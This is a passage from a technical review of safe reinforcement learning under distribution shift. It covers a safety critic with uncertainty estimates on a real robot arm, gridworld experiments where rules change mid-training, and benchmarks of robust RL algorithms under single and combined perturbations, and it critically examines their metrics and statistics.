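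*Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) introduced this way of estimating uncertainty, which needs only one network and one calculation. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, found gaps in its mathematics and consider it a heuristic, so experiments are needed to test whether ν reflects the amount of relevant data. Shithil and Liu trained critics on 20, 100 or 200 runs in which the arm got stuck between two video ports, and tested them on 50 other runs from the same spot. Uncertainty fell as training data increased, which is encouraging, but more data from anywhere on the board might have had the same effect. Adding 180 runs from a different spot to the 20-run set would check this.

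### Learning on the arm

Each method trained in three separate sessions of three hours. The setup stayed the same throughout, so the violations during training measure exploration risk. After each session, the final policy made 50 attempts. The averages were:

| Method | Success of final policy (%) | Unsafe events per session |
|---|---|---|
| SERL, a learning system for real robots | 71 | 56 |
| SAC | 61 | 49 |
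| SAC with a penalty for violations | 70 | 37 |
| SQRL-style critic | 68 | 35 |
| SEVI, risk only | 66 | 32 |
| SEVI, risk and uncertainty | 83 | 15 |

The last three methods share one recovery policy, so the differences between them come from the critic and its rule for intervening. SEVI had 57 per cent fewer unsafe events than the SQRL-style critic. The standard deviations between sessions were only 4 and 3 events, so this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The reductions in simulation were smaller, at 30 per cent for the blocks and 13 per cent for the nut.

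Shithil and Liu report only success for the 50 final attempts, so nobody can subtract the violations the finished policy would still commit. They also don't say whether the recovery policy could still intervene in those attempts. If it could, it may account for part of the 83 per cent.

The intervention curves come from one session per method. SEVI intervened less often as the task policy improved, while the SQRL-style critic's intervention rate fluctuated more. After 175 minutes, SEVI had a success rate of 84 per cent and took 7.6 seconds per cycle, compared with 69 per cent and 11.4 seconds for the SQRL-style critic.

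Totals for all the sessions would help, because a rule with two triggers may do better just by intervening more often. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by comparing two safety monitors at the same rejection rate. Its robot policy predicts what the cameras will show after its next few movements, and a separate network, Safe-Guard, rates the danger. Safe-Guard reduced hazardous simulated trials from 27.0 to 10.8 per cent, compared with 15.3 per cent for the other monitor.

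### The critic on unfamiliar scenes

The second evaluation tests the safety critic separately from learning. Shithil and Liu collected separate rollouts in familiar and altered scenes and compared the critic's warnings with what happened. In the simulated block task, they changed the camera angle and the position and alignment of the stack. In the nut task, they moved the nut and the peg. Only the USB rollouts come from the real arm. For the altered scenes in that task, they added new objects near the slot, rearranged the cables and changed the visual layout.

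The goal and the definition of a violation stayed the same. Most of these changes affect the starting state or the observation, but a cable can also alter the transitions by pushing against the connector. The block results combine camera and stack changes, so they don't show which was harder for the critic.

In a similar test, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) counts a warning at any step of a failed rollout as a detection, and a warning at any step of a successful one as a false alarm. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe rollouts detected and the share of safe rollouts without a false alarm. Guessing gives 50 per cent. SEVI's results, in per cent, were:

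| Task | Scenes | Unsafe rollouts detected | Safe rollouts without a warning | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Familiar | 92 | 94 | 93 |
| Blocks | Altered | 73 | 88 | 80 |
| Nut | Familiar | 66 | 83 | 75 |
| Nut | Altered | 48 | 83 | 65 |
| USB | Familiar | 82 | 86 | 84 |
| USB | Altered | 57 | 91 | 74 |

SEVI had the highest balanced accuracy in every row. On the altered USB task, a group of five critics reached 64 per cent and the SQRL-style critic reached 58. But SEVI's share of missed unsafe rollouts on that task rose from 18 to 43 per cent, an increase that the ten-point drop in its balanced accuracy understates.

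On the altered USB task, the critic gave fewer warnings in both safe and unsafe rollouts. This is also surprising, because if uncertainty rises in unfamiliar scenes, the critic should give more warnings there, including more false alarms.

Another result is hard to reconcile with the intervention rule. Adding uncertainty as a second trigger can only add warnings, so with the same critic and risk threshold, the share of safe rollouts without a warning can't rise. Yet the version with uncertainty had a higher share than the risk-only version in all six comparisons, including 91 per cent against 64 on the altered USB task. The two versions must differ in something else, perhaps their thresholds or training, and that difference may also have affected the learning results. Shithil and Liu state that they kept the critic and thresholds fixed in a further test on the real arm. Adding uncertainty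 still reduced unsafe events in that test, from 32 to 16 with one recovery behaviour and from 33 to 15 with another.

Calibration worsened less than detection did. Predictions are well calibrated if, for example, 80 per cent of those made with 80 per cent confidence are correct. On the USB task, the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose only from 0.07 to 0.09. The Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, rose from 0.04 to 0.07.

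A critic can be well calibrated and still detect no failures. If 10 per cent of rollouts fail, a critic that gives every rollout a 90 per cent chance of being safe has no calibration error. Average precision, which is low when many warnings are false, fell from 0.96 to 0.39. It also depends on how common the cases to be detected are, and the paper doesn't give their share in either set.

### Measuring how unfamiliar a scene is

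To measure the size of the shift, Shithil and Liu used the critic's internal features, the numbers it computes just before its output. Let z be the features for one input, and μ their average over familiar rollouts. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance is:

$$M(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

Suppose there are only two features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. If an input deviates from the average by a in the first feature and b in the second, the formula becomes:

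$$M = \sqrt{\frac{a^2 - 1.6\,ab + b^2}{0.36}}$$

| Input | a | b | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features high | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 2.11 |
| One high, one low | 2 | −2 | 2.83 | 6.32 |

The ordinary distance is the same for both inputs, but the second has three times the Mahalanobis distance because familiar rollouts rarely combine a high value with a low one.

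On the USB task, familiar rollouts had an average distance of about 1.2, and altered ones had distances above 8.5. The first figure is oddly low. When M² is averaged over the same data used to compute μ and Σ, it equals the number of features. The critic's hidden layers have 256 units, so a typical distance should be around 16, while an average of 1.2 would fit one or two features. Shithil and Liu may have compressed or rescaled the features, but the paper doesn't describe doing so. If both figures come from the same calculation, the gap still indicates a large shift, but neither figure is comparable with distances in other studies.

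The measure can also misjudge what is familiar. It works best if the features follow a bell-shaped distribution, but Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that the features of many image classifiers don't. For one classifier, a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images also accepted 58 per cent of unfamiliar ones.

Even an accurate distance doesn't measure danger. A bright toy beside the motherboard could change the features a lot without affecting the insertion, while a cable a few millimetres out of place could block the slot but barely change the features. Moving the cables in small steps, like the sweep of gust strengths for the drone, would show how detection changes as they move farther.

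### From a warning to a prevented accident

If the critic blocks an action on the live arm, nobody finds out whether that action would have caused a violation. In a recorded rollout, the arm has already carried out the action, so the outcome is known. Researchers can also test every critic on the same recorded failures, whereas in live learning each policy gets into different situations.

But a recording can't react to the critic. Shithil and Liu didn't run the arm in the altered scenes with the recovery policy ready to intervene. The share of violations that such a system prevents is roughly

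$$\text{prevented} = \text{detected} \times \text{detected in time} \times \text{recovery works}$$

where the second and third factors are shares of what remains after the one before. Suppose 90 per cent of detections come early enough and recovery then works 80 per cent of the time. With SEVI's 82 per cent detection in familiar scenes, the system would prevent 59 per cent of violations. With the 57 per cent in altered scenes, it would prevent 41 per cent, or fewer if recovery also works less well there.

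The recordings supply only the first factor. On the USB task, SEVI's detections came on average 26 per cent of the way through the 12-second episode, at about 3.1 seconds, but this doesn't show how much time remained before the violation. The recovery policy also needs its own test. According to *SafeExplorer* (2026), the starting states a designer picks can differ from the states a learning policy drives the robot into.

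Errors can also build up once the robot acts. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) models a robot whose errors disturb the scene and make further errors more likely. If the error probability starts at 10 per cent and each error adds 5 percentage points, then after 18 errors the robot errs at every step. A recording never reaches these states because its next image is the same whatever the robot does.

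*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) reports both kinds of test for two measures of uncertainty. In a simulated driving task, the measures had balanced accuracies of 94 and 93 per cent. In a block task much like SEVI's, filters using these measures let the robot fail in 20 and 18 per cent of runs, compared with 41 per cent without a filter. But the second filter left 28 per cent of runs unfinished, compared with 8 per cent for the first. The comparison isn't strict because the tasks differ, but it shows that measures with similar accuracy can lead to different behaviour.

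Seo and colleagues also found a useful compromise for real hardware. They turned the filter on and replayed the commands from 50 runs in which their arm had toppled a Jenga tower. The commands were fixed, but the filter could override them and the tower was real, so the test included recovery.

The experiment missing from SEVI would be practical to run. Three final policies could each make 50 attempts in every combination of familiar or altered scene and recovery policy on or off. That is 600 attempts of at most 12 seconds each, or at most two hours of motion, plus resets.

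### What a laboratory can afford to repeat

Robot manipulation studies often have only 10 to 60 trials, according to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026). With 20 trials, a difference between 60 and 70 per cent success may be noise, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives an example in which one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17, but there is still an 11 per cent probability that the second is better.

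SEVI's 150 final attempts per method are five times SAFTER's 30 trials per real map, but they come from only three trained policies. The reported spreads are also suspiciously small. If three policies each had a true success rate of 70 per cent, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 6.5 points between sets of 50 attempts, but the reported figure is 3 or 4 points for all six methods. Using the same starting positions every time could explain this, but then the spreads would be of little use for judging results from new positions.

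Scoring partial progress instead of only pass or fail can reduce the number of trials a test needs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites work in which this scoring took 18 trials to establish a difference that took 80 with pass-or-fail scoring. Similarly, a safety tester could record the peak contact force instead of only whether it exceeded the limit. The survey also reports that pairing real trials with simulated ones saves up to a quarter of the hardware trials if their results correlate closely, and none if they don't.

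*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) focuses on failures that require a human to step in, such as an object pushed out of reach. In its experiments on a real arm, a safety critic with a recovery policy reduced these failures by 73.1 per cent. The timing of human help can affect the count. Shithil and Liu treat a continuous failure as one event until someone resets the robot, so a quick operator gives it more chances to fail again. An operator who stops the arm just before contact lowers the count, because the failure never happens.

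A critic needs examples of failure to learn from, but nobody would collect hundreds of examples of an arm striking a person. Other failures can damage the robot. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) notes that a four-legged robot that falls while learning to run may be too damaged for further trials. Shithil and Liu could collect 250 runs in which the arm got stuck between the video ports, and Seo and colleagues could record 90 failures with the Jenga tower, because neither kind of failure does much harm.

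Researchers can stage a hazard that would otherwise be too rare to measure. Shan and colleagues staged one on a real robot arm, where Safe-Guard reduced hazardous outcomes from 43 to 6 in 60 trials. Staged trials show whether a safeguard works when the hazard occurs, but not how often the hazard would occur in normal use. Measuring that frequency takes far more trials.

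## A change of environment while the agent is still learning

Shithil and Liu separated learning from changed conditions, but outside a laboratory, a floor can become slippery during training. An environment is non-stationary if its rules change while the agent is interacting with it. Wibowo and colleagues introduced such changes one at a time in a gridworld, so exploration and distribution shift occur together in their experiments.

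### Five changes at episode 250

The grid measures 30 by 30 cells and has ten obstacles and one goal. The agent can move in four directions or stay where it is, and it sees only a small square of cells around it. If it tries to move into an obstacle or off the grid, it stays in its cell. A2C, PPO and DQN train on this grid for 400 episodes. Rainbow builds on DQN, and both learn from a store of past experience.

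After episode 250, one of the five rules in the factorisation changes, and the agent goes on learning for another 150 episodes:

| Rule | Episodes 1–250 | Episodes 251–400 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The agent starts on the bottom side | It starts on the right side |
| Observation | The view is accurate | Everything in the view appears one cell off in both directions |
| Choice of action | The software compares exact action scores | It rounds the scores to fixed steps first |
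| Transition | Obstacles stand still | Obstacles move one cell per step |
| Reward | Move −0.0001, obstacle −10, goal +10 | Move −0.1, obstacle −1, goal +1 |

In a sixth condition, the control, nothing changes. Wibowo and colleagues ran each algorithm five times in every condition. They measured the success rate, which is the share of the previous 50 episodes in which the agent reached the goal. Just before the change, it averaged 95.8 per cent for DQN, 81.3 for A2C and 73.3 for PPO. The cells below give the average after the change, the lowest point and the value at the end, all in per cent:

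| Change | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55.3 / 29.2 / 48.4 | 72.4 / 57.6 / 80.8 | 59.3 / 33.2 / 62.4 |
| Observation | 44.0 / 16.8 / 61.2 | 55.6 / 33.2 / 65.2 | 75.6 / 54.0 / 90.0 |
| Choice of action | 86.7 / 72.4 / 77.2 | 82.0 / 75.6 / 78.4 | 80.7 / 74.8 / 82.8 |
| Transition | 80.4 / 66.0 / 91.2 | 58.5 / 40.8 / 43.6 | 45.8 / 29.2 / 40.4 |
| Reward | 74.7 / 45.6 / 68.4 | 62.6 / 53.2 / 60.8 | 67.9 / 50.0 / 62.0 |

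DQN recovered best from moving obstacles, which harmed PPO the most. The displaced view caused a sharp drop in DQN and A2C, but PPO finished at 90 per cent. After the starting side changed, A2C returned to its old level, while DQN ended at about half of its old level. Rounding the scores did the least damage, although DQN declined late in the run. The new rewards lowered all three success rates, and none fully recovered.

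The ranking of the algorithms changed too. DQN led before the change, followed by A2C and PPO. At the end of the run, that order held only with moving obstacles, and it was reversed with the displaced view and the rounded scores. Wibowo and colleagues caution that several differences between algorithms are small compared with the variation between runs. With rounded scores, the gaps are only a few points, so that reversal is weak evidence of a real change in ranking.

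*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) also found that the gap between methods depends on what changes. After the observations were reversed, A2C had a normalised score of 0.326 and a method called Disco had 0.992. After the reward's sign was reversed, both scored close to 1.

Because the agents were still improving, their success rate could rise even after a harmful change, so the control condition is needed to measure the harm. With the displaced view, PPO's average success rate rose from 73.3 to 75.6 per cent, but this was at least five points lower than in the control. PPO did better in the control than in any changed condition, including the one with rounded scores, where it averaged 80.7 per cent. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same effect in agents that went through 20 environments in a row.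 When learning was slow, the first 20 episodes in a new environment could go better than the last 20 in the old one.

The averages over all 400 episodes imply that DQN succeeded in about 99 per cent of episodes in the control after episode 250. Moving obstacles therefore lowered its success rate by about 19 percentage points, compared with the 15 that a simple before-and-after comparison gives.

### The shift adaptation score

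Wibowo and colleagues combine the drop and the recovery into one number, the shift adaptation score. It uses performance on a scale from 0 to 1 and has these parts:

- $Z_{\text{pre}}$ and $Z_{\text{post}}$ are the average performance before and after the change, here over 50 and 150 episodes.
- $Z_{\text{end}}$ is the performance at the end.
- $T$ is the recovery time, the number of episodes from the change until performance has passed its lowest point and reached a target, here 0.90. It is zero if no recovery is necessary and 150 if the agent never reaches the target.
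- $G$ is the recovery gain, the rise from the lowest point to the end.

The first step adjusts the average after the change towards the average before it:

$$Z_{\text{final}} = Z_{\text{post}} + \frac{1-Z_{\text{post}}}{2-Z_{\text{post}}}\,(Z_{\text{pre}}-Z_{\text{post}})$$

The score is then:

$$\text{SAS} = \frac{\sqrt{Z_{\text{final}}\,Z_{\text{end}}}}{1+\frac{T}{150}\,(1-G)(1-Z_{\text{end}})}$$

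The numerator is high only if the agent does well both on average and at the end. The denominator penalises a slow recovery, but less if the agent's performance rebounds a long way or ends high.

For DQN with moving obstacles, the average falls from 0.958 before the change to 0.804 after it. The end value is 0.912, the recovery time is 91 episodes and the gain is 0.252.

1. $Z_{\text{final}}$ = 0.804 + (0.196 ÷ 1.196) × 0.154 = 0.829
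2. Numerator: √(0.829 × 0.912) = 0.870
3. Denominator: 1 + (91 ÷ 150) × 0.748 × 0.088 = 1.040
4. Score: 0.870 ÷ 1.040 = 0.84

The published score is 0.837, an average of the scores of the five runs. The full set is:

| Change | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Observation | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Choice of action | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
| Transition | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
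| Reward | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |

The ranking can depend on the measure used. After rounding, DQN had the highest average success rate of the three but the lowest final success rate, and it ranked second by adaptation score.

An agent's earlier success also raises its score. Suppose two agents both average 0.804 after a change, but one fell from 0.958 and the other rose from 0.40. The first gets a higher $Z_{\text{final}}$ (0.829, against 0.738 for the second) even though it got worse. Wibowo and colleagues want the score to favour consistently good agents, which is reasonable, but this makes it a poor measure of the damage a change does.

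Recovery times also need careful interpretation because the target of 0.90 is higher than A2C or PPO had averaged before the change. An A2C run that drops from 0.81 to 0.75 and climbs back to 0.85 counts as never having recovered. PPO's average recovery time after rounding was 30.0 episodes, the same average that would result if four runs needed no recovery and the fifth never reached the target.

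### The first episode after the change

Wibowo and colleagues report the immediate impact separately, as the difference between the last measurement before the change and the first one after it. The agent has not yet learned anything from the new conditions, so this difference shows how well its old policy performs under the new rule. The adaptation score describes what happens as learning continues. An agent may do badly in the first episode and adapt quickly, or start well and get worse.

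In this experiment, though, the immediate impact is hard to interpret. The success rate covers 50 episodes, so a single episode can change it by at most 0.02. DQN's immediate impact for the new starting side was −0.020, the largest drop possible, so all five runs must have failed their first episode. Freezing the policy at episode 250 and running it for a few hundred episodes under each rule would give a much better estimate.

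The 50-episode average also delays the measured recovery. If an agent with a perfect record failed the first ten episodes after the change and then never again, its success rate would fall to 80 per cent and stay there until episode 50. It would reach the target only at episode 55, although the agent had recovered after ten episodes.

### Recovery is not safety

None of these figures includes violations, so an agent that bumps into obstacles 20 times on its way to the goal is rated as successful as one that never touches them. Return doesn't measure safety any better, particularly when the reward rule changes. An agent that makes 40 clean moves and then reaches the goal has a return of almost 10 under the old rewards and −3 under the new ones. The new rewards also make the penalty for a collision much smaller relative to the penalty for a move, from 100,000 times as large to ten times.

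Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, measured cost separately. Their simulated four-legged robot loses two legs, gets them back and later loses the other two, with a change every million steps. It earns reward for running and incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed limit. Some of the algorithms use elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which discourages changes to the network parameters that mattered most in earlier conditions. Forgetting is the share of its learned reward that the robot has lost when a familiar condition returns:

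| Algorithm | Final reward | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with EWC | 3,645 | 0.008 | 11,062 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2,676 | 0.001 | 1,010 |
| Safe EWC, which subtracts cost from reward | 2,690 | 0.051 | 312 |

PPO with EWC adapted well and forgot almost nothing, so it would have ranked first in a test that measured only recovery, but its cost was 35 times that of Safe EWC.

As with Doggo in Safety Gym, a low cost may only mean that the robot achieves little. In another test by Coursey and colleagues, a robot arm had to do simple tasks without tipping over a coffee mug. A PID-Lagrangian method had the lowest cost but completed only 1 per cent of its tasks, compared with 89 per cent for plain PPO.

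### Three sources of failure at once

Even a correct count of collisions after episode 250 would combine collisions from three causes. The old policy may not suit the new rule, the agent still tries some random actions, and its policy is changing as it learns again.

The reward change shows how much the third cause can matter. The agent's input includes walls, obstacles and the goal, but not the reward, so a frozen copy of DQN would have acted as before and reached the goal just as often. The learning agent's success rate fell from 96 to 46 per cent, which only renewed learning can explain. Part of the drop may come from DQN's store of experience, which still contained the old rewards. Some of it may be a correct response to the new rule. If staying put carries no penalty, a goal 40 moves away isn't worth reaching, since the trip loses 4 points and the goal earns 1.

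Random actions are harder to judge because they can cause accidents and also help the agent recover. *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (2026) describes an agent that had almost stopped exploring by the time its gridworld changed. It kept following an obsolete policy, and its performance stayed low. Turning off random actions when the environment changes may prevent collisions in the short term but leave the agent with a bad policy permanently.

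### A frozen copy beside a learning copy

The snapshot test for Safety Gym can be extended to separate the three causes. At episode 250, the tester saves the agent and makes three copies. One is frozen and takes no random actions, one is frozen but keeps its exploration noise, and the third goes on learning. All of them face the same starting positions and the same obstacle movements. The tester also runs the first copy under the old rule to get a baseline. Suppose the numbers of collisions in each block of 50 episodes are:

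| Copy | Rule | Episodes 251–300 | Episodes 301–350 | Episodes 351–400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, noise off | Old | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Frozen, noise off | New | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Frozen, noise on | New | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Learning | New | 28 | 17 | 5 |

With V for the number of collisions, the learning copy's total in any block splits into four parts:

$$V_{\text{learn}}^{\text{new}} = \underbrace{V_{\text{off}}^{\text{old}}}_{\text{baseline}} + \underbrace{V_{\text{off}}^{\text{new}} - V_{\text{off}}^{\text{old}}}_{\text{new rule}} + \underbrace{V_{\text{on}}^{\text{new}} - V_{\text{off}}^{\text{new}}}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{V_{\text{learn}}^{\text{new}} - V_{\text{on}}^{\text{new}}}_{\text{renewed learning}}$$

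In the first block, 28 = 2 + 13 + 4 + 9, so learning adds nine collisions. In the last block, 5 = 2 + 13 + 4 − 14, so learning prevents 14 collisions. The learning term also includes the effect of any change in the amount of noise during training. Running snapshots of the learning copy with the noise off would separate that effect.

Over all 150 episodes, the learning copy has 50 collisions and the frozen copy without noise has 45, so freezing the agent would have been slightly safer. But the learning copy now has ten fewer collisions per block than the frozen copy. If the rates stay the same, their totals will be equal after another 25 episodes.

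*Online State-Representation Adaptation under Synthetic Interaction-Cue Remapping* (2026) compares a frozen and an adaptive learner that started from the same mapping between cues and states after a change. In episodes 81 to 100, the frozen learner chose the right action 64.6 per cent of the time and the adaptive one 93.4 per cent. The difference of 28.8 points has a wide 95 per cent interval, from 8.7 to 53.2, because the benefit varied a lot between the six environments. Accuracy that late in the run also does not measure mistakes made while adapting, although the adaptive learner earned more over all 100 episodes.

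A tester should check what "frozen" means in each study. The frozen version in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* keeps part of the learning rule's memory fixed, but the agent's own parameters continue to change, so it is a learning copy in the sense used here.

### Systems that never stop learning

All this assumes a clear boundary between learning and use. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many deployed systems should have no such boundary. Their argument applies to systems that still receive a reliable reward after deployment and work in a world too complex for any finite training phase to cover. Parts wear out, goals change, new situations arise, and the system's own actions alter the world. A frozen policy then gets worse until someone retrains it. In their example of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a fixed policy fails as friction builds up, while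 one that keeps learning maintains its performance.

They also reject the view that fixed policies are safer because engineers can test them thoroughly before release. The environment may have changed since those tests. Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day and completes a cycle of deployment and learning every one and a half to two hours. Any violation by a system like this happens during both learning and use, so classifying it as one or the other seems pointless.

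The objection is right about the labels, but the comparison between copies doesn't depend on them. An engineer can save a copy of the system at noon on any day, let the original keep learning, and compare the two over the following hours. The difference is the effect of learning since noon, whether or not anyone calls that period training. Both copies face the same changes in the world, so the test can run while those changes continue.

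Outside a simulator, the two copies usually can't act in the same place at the same time. Behdin and colleagues describe how the ride company Lyft alternated between policies in its live service to measure their effects. Alternating works less well when actions have lasting consequences. If one policy sends most drivers to the airport, they are still there when the next policy starts, so part of the first policy's effect is counted as the second's.

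Measuring rare violations also takes a lot of data. Distinguishing a violation rate of 1.0 per cent from one of 1.2 per cent with reasonable confidence would take more than 40,000 episodes for each copy. A service with millions of requests a day can collect that many between updates, but a robot arm cannot.

Repeating the comparison would also help decide whether a system should be learning at all. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that existing methods generally have no criterion for when an environment changes faster than an agent can safely adapt. The collision table suggests one, because the learning copy takes 175 episodes after the change to draw level with the frozen copy. If a similar change came every 100 episodes, and the frozen copy did no worse after later changes than after the first, the learning copy would have 45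 collisions between changes and the frozen copy 30. Learning would then make the system less safe, even though the learning copy improved after every change.

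## Single and combined shifts, and how to measure their interaction

Wibowo and colleagues changed one rule per run, so they always knew which rule had caused a drop in success. Outside a laboratory, two or more changes often apply at the same time, which is called a compound shift. For example, a delivery robot that moves to a new warehouse may face a slippery floor, a slow wireless link and poor lighting. The harm from a compound shift may be larger or smaller than the sum of the harms from each change alone, and the difference is the interaction.

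Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, tested changes both singly and together. Their library contains 17 robust algorithms, which aim to keep working when conditions change, and six standard ones for comparison. The tests cover 273 perturbation configurations, each specifying a task, what changes in it and by how much. Of these, 220 form a broad comparison across tasks, 44 test one source of change at a time, and nine test combined changes.

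In the main tests, each algorithm trains with five random seeds, usually on the unaltered task. The frozen policy then runs for 20 episodes in every condition. Because the tasks use different rewards, Chen and colleagues convert the mean return R to a common scale:

$$S = 100 \times \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

A score of zero usually corresponds to a random policy and 100 to a good reference policy. Like the gridworld's adaptation score, this score measures task performance, not violations.

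### What a method claims to resist

For each robust method, Chen and colleagues record the algorithm it builds on, the way it changes learning, and the kind of shift it is meant to resist. They distinguish six sources of shift. Counting each variant separately, the 17 methods divide as follows:

| Source of shift | Methods that target it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics, such as mass, friction or wind | 11 | DR draws new physical parameters for every training episode |
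| Observation | 4 | ATLA trains the policy against an adversary that falsifies its observations |
| Semantics, such as appearance or the position of a goal | 2 | RSC alters recorded experience to break misleading correlations |
| Action | 0 | |
| Reward or cost | 0 | |
| Latency, meaning delays | 0 | |

The experiments covered 22 settings on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to see whether the target predicts the results. The settings were run once for online methods, which learn by interacting with the environment, and once for offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of recordings. Among the online methods, DR-SAC did best with changed dynamics and delayed commands, while ATLA-SA, a version of ATLA with a memory of the last 100 steps, did best with disturbed observations and actions. The best offline method varied by source.

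Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's claimed target does not reliably predict its strengths. I would put this more mildly for the online methods, because the ones that did best under dynamics and observation shifts were each designed for that kind of shift. Their claimed targets did not indicate how well the same two methods would cope with delays and disturbed actions, which no method in the library targets. These results come from one simulated robot, so the ranking could change on another.

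In the 220-configuration comparison, 212 configurations change physical properties such as gravity, friction, motor strength or the shape of the body. The other eight distort the actions, and none adds noise to the observations. A method designed for bad sensors can therefore do poorly in this comparison even if it handles bad sensors well.

The policies' training also differs. For the three walking and running robots, DR-SAC trains with gravity, body shape and motor strength between 0.9 and 1.1 times normal. The mildest test level uses 0.9 and 1.1. Those values are outside SAC's training conditions but at the edge of DR-SAC's, so the test measures a shift for SAC and little or none for DR-SAC. ATLA and ATLA-SA also train for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for PPO. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because the original ATLA experiments had it, but some of ATLA's advantage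 over PPO may come from the longer training.

The underlying algorithm can account for even more of an apparent gain. Three of the offline methods train their policies on generated futures, and all three build on a standard algorithm called IQL. They score 9.8 points more than the average of the six standard algorithms, but only 2.5 points more than IQL, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.3 to 4.9. IQL without the robust part therefore accounts for about three quarters of the apparent gain.

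### When the changes get larger

Chen and colleagues sort the changes into four levels, Q1 to Q4. For Hopper's gravity, these are deviations of 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent in either direction. Both groups of algorithms performed worse at each successive level, and the robust methods' average lead fell from 10.3 points at Q1 to 5.1 at Q4.

A lead measured in points can shrink because all the scores fall. Suppose the robust methods fell from 60 to 30 and the standard ones from 50 to 25. The lead would drop from 10 points to 5, although the robust methods would still score 20 per cent more. The actual fall from 10.3 to 5.1 points is a problem for anyone who needs a certain minimum performance, but it doesn't prove that the robust methods lose their relative advantage.

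The levels also mean different things in different tasks. In a reaching task for a robot arm, levels Q1 to Q4 multiply motor strength by 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 2. Doubling the motors' strength isn't obviously a harsher test than cutting it to a tenth. This problem affects comparisons between different disturbances, but a sweep of one disturbance in one task avoids it.

### Equal numbers, unequal strength

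The same difficulty affects the noise tests on HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot mentioned at the outset. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, ran them with PPO, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 or 0.15. Their benchmark can disturb observations, actions, rewards and the environment itself. The clean return was 5,751, and Wibowo and colleagues list the others:

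| Where the noise enters | When | Return at 0.10 | Return at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Test only | 901 | 616 |
| Action | Test only | 3,790 | 3,072 |
| Reward | Training only | 6,812 | 6,351 |

The larger loss under observation noise doesn't prove that this robot needs better sensors more than better motors, because 0.10 has a different meaning in each test.

Each motor command in HalfCheetah is between −1 and 1, so noise of 0.10 is a twentieth of the full range. The observation consists of 17 numbers with different units. An error of 0.10 radians in a joint angle is nearly six degrees, which could matter a great deal, but an error of 0.10 radians per second in the measured speed of a joint may hardly matter if the joint is turning at several radians per second.

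Action noise reaches the motors directly, while observation noise first passes through the policy, which can amplify it. If a policy changes its command by 5 units for each unit of change in an observation, an error of 0.10 in that observation shifts the command by 0.50. The same error would shift the command less if the policy were less sensitive to that observation.

One remedy, used by Chen and colleagues, is to scale the noise for each observation to its usual variation, so that a setting of 0.10 means a tenth of a standard deviation for both angles and speeds. They also use fixed-size noise, whose strength at a given label depends on its distribution. Uniform noise between −0.10 and 0.10 has a standard deviation of only 0.058, so it is weaker than Gaussian noise labelled 0.10.

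Changes of equal size may not do equal harm, though, whichever formula is used to measure them. Chen and colleagues also tested π0.5, the vision-language-action policy from the moving-hazard experiments, on inserting a battery into a computer mouse. The strongest blur altered the camera images by only 13 per cent but left the policy with a third of its normal performance. A brightness change altered them about seven times as much and barely affected performance. It is probably best to compare changes at the sizes found on the real robot. Chen and colleagues measured a delay of 83 milliseconds and command noise of 0.020 radians on theirs and marked both on their scales. An engineer can learn what to fix on that robot by comparing the damage at those two points, but not by comparing it at 0.10 on both scales.

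The reward test compares policies that were trained differently, so it measures whether noisy training improves a policy, not how well a trained policy performs under a disturbance. Noisy training appears to give an 18 per cent improvement at 0.10. But Gu and colleagues typically used three seeds for single-agent tasks, and three lucky training runs might produce the same gain.

### When changes arrive together

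Chen and colleagues built two compound scenarios from settings that other researchers had used to prepare policies for real robots. The first alters Hopper's friction, mass and motor strength, occasionally pushes its body, adds noise to its motor commands, and introduces a delay of one or two control steps. In the second, a robot arm must push an object to a goal that has been moved 25 centimetres from its usual place. The arm's mass, joint damping and motor strength also change, its sensors are noisy, and its control timing is irregular.

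They ran both scenarios with ATLA-SA and RORL, the strongest online and offline methods. Changed dynamics lowered scores the most in both tasks. Latency had the second-largest effect for Hopper, lowering its score by about two-thirds, because a robot that has to balance falls if it corrects too late. For the arm, moving the goal had the second-largest effect, lowering the score by about a quarter. With all the changes combined, both methods scored less than half their scores on the unaltered tasks, and less than with any single source of change.

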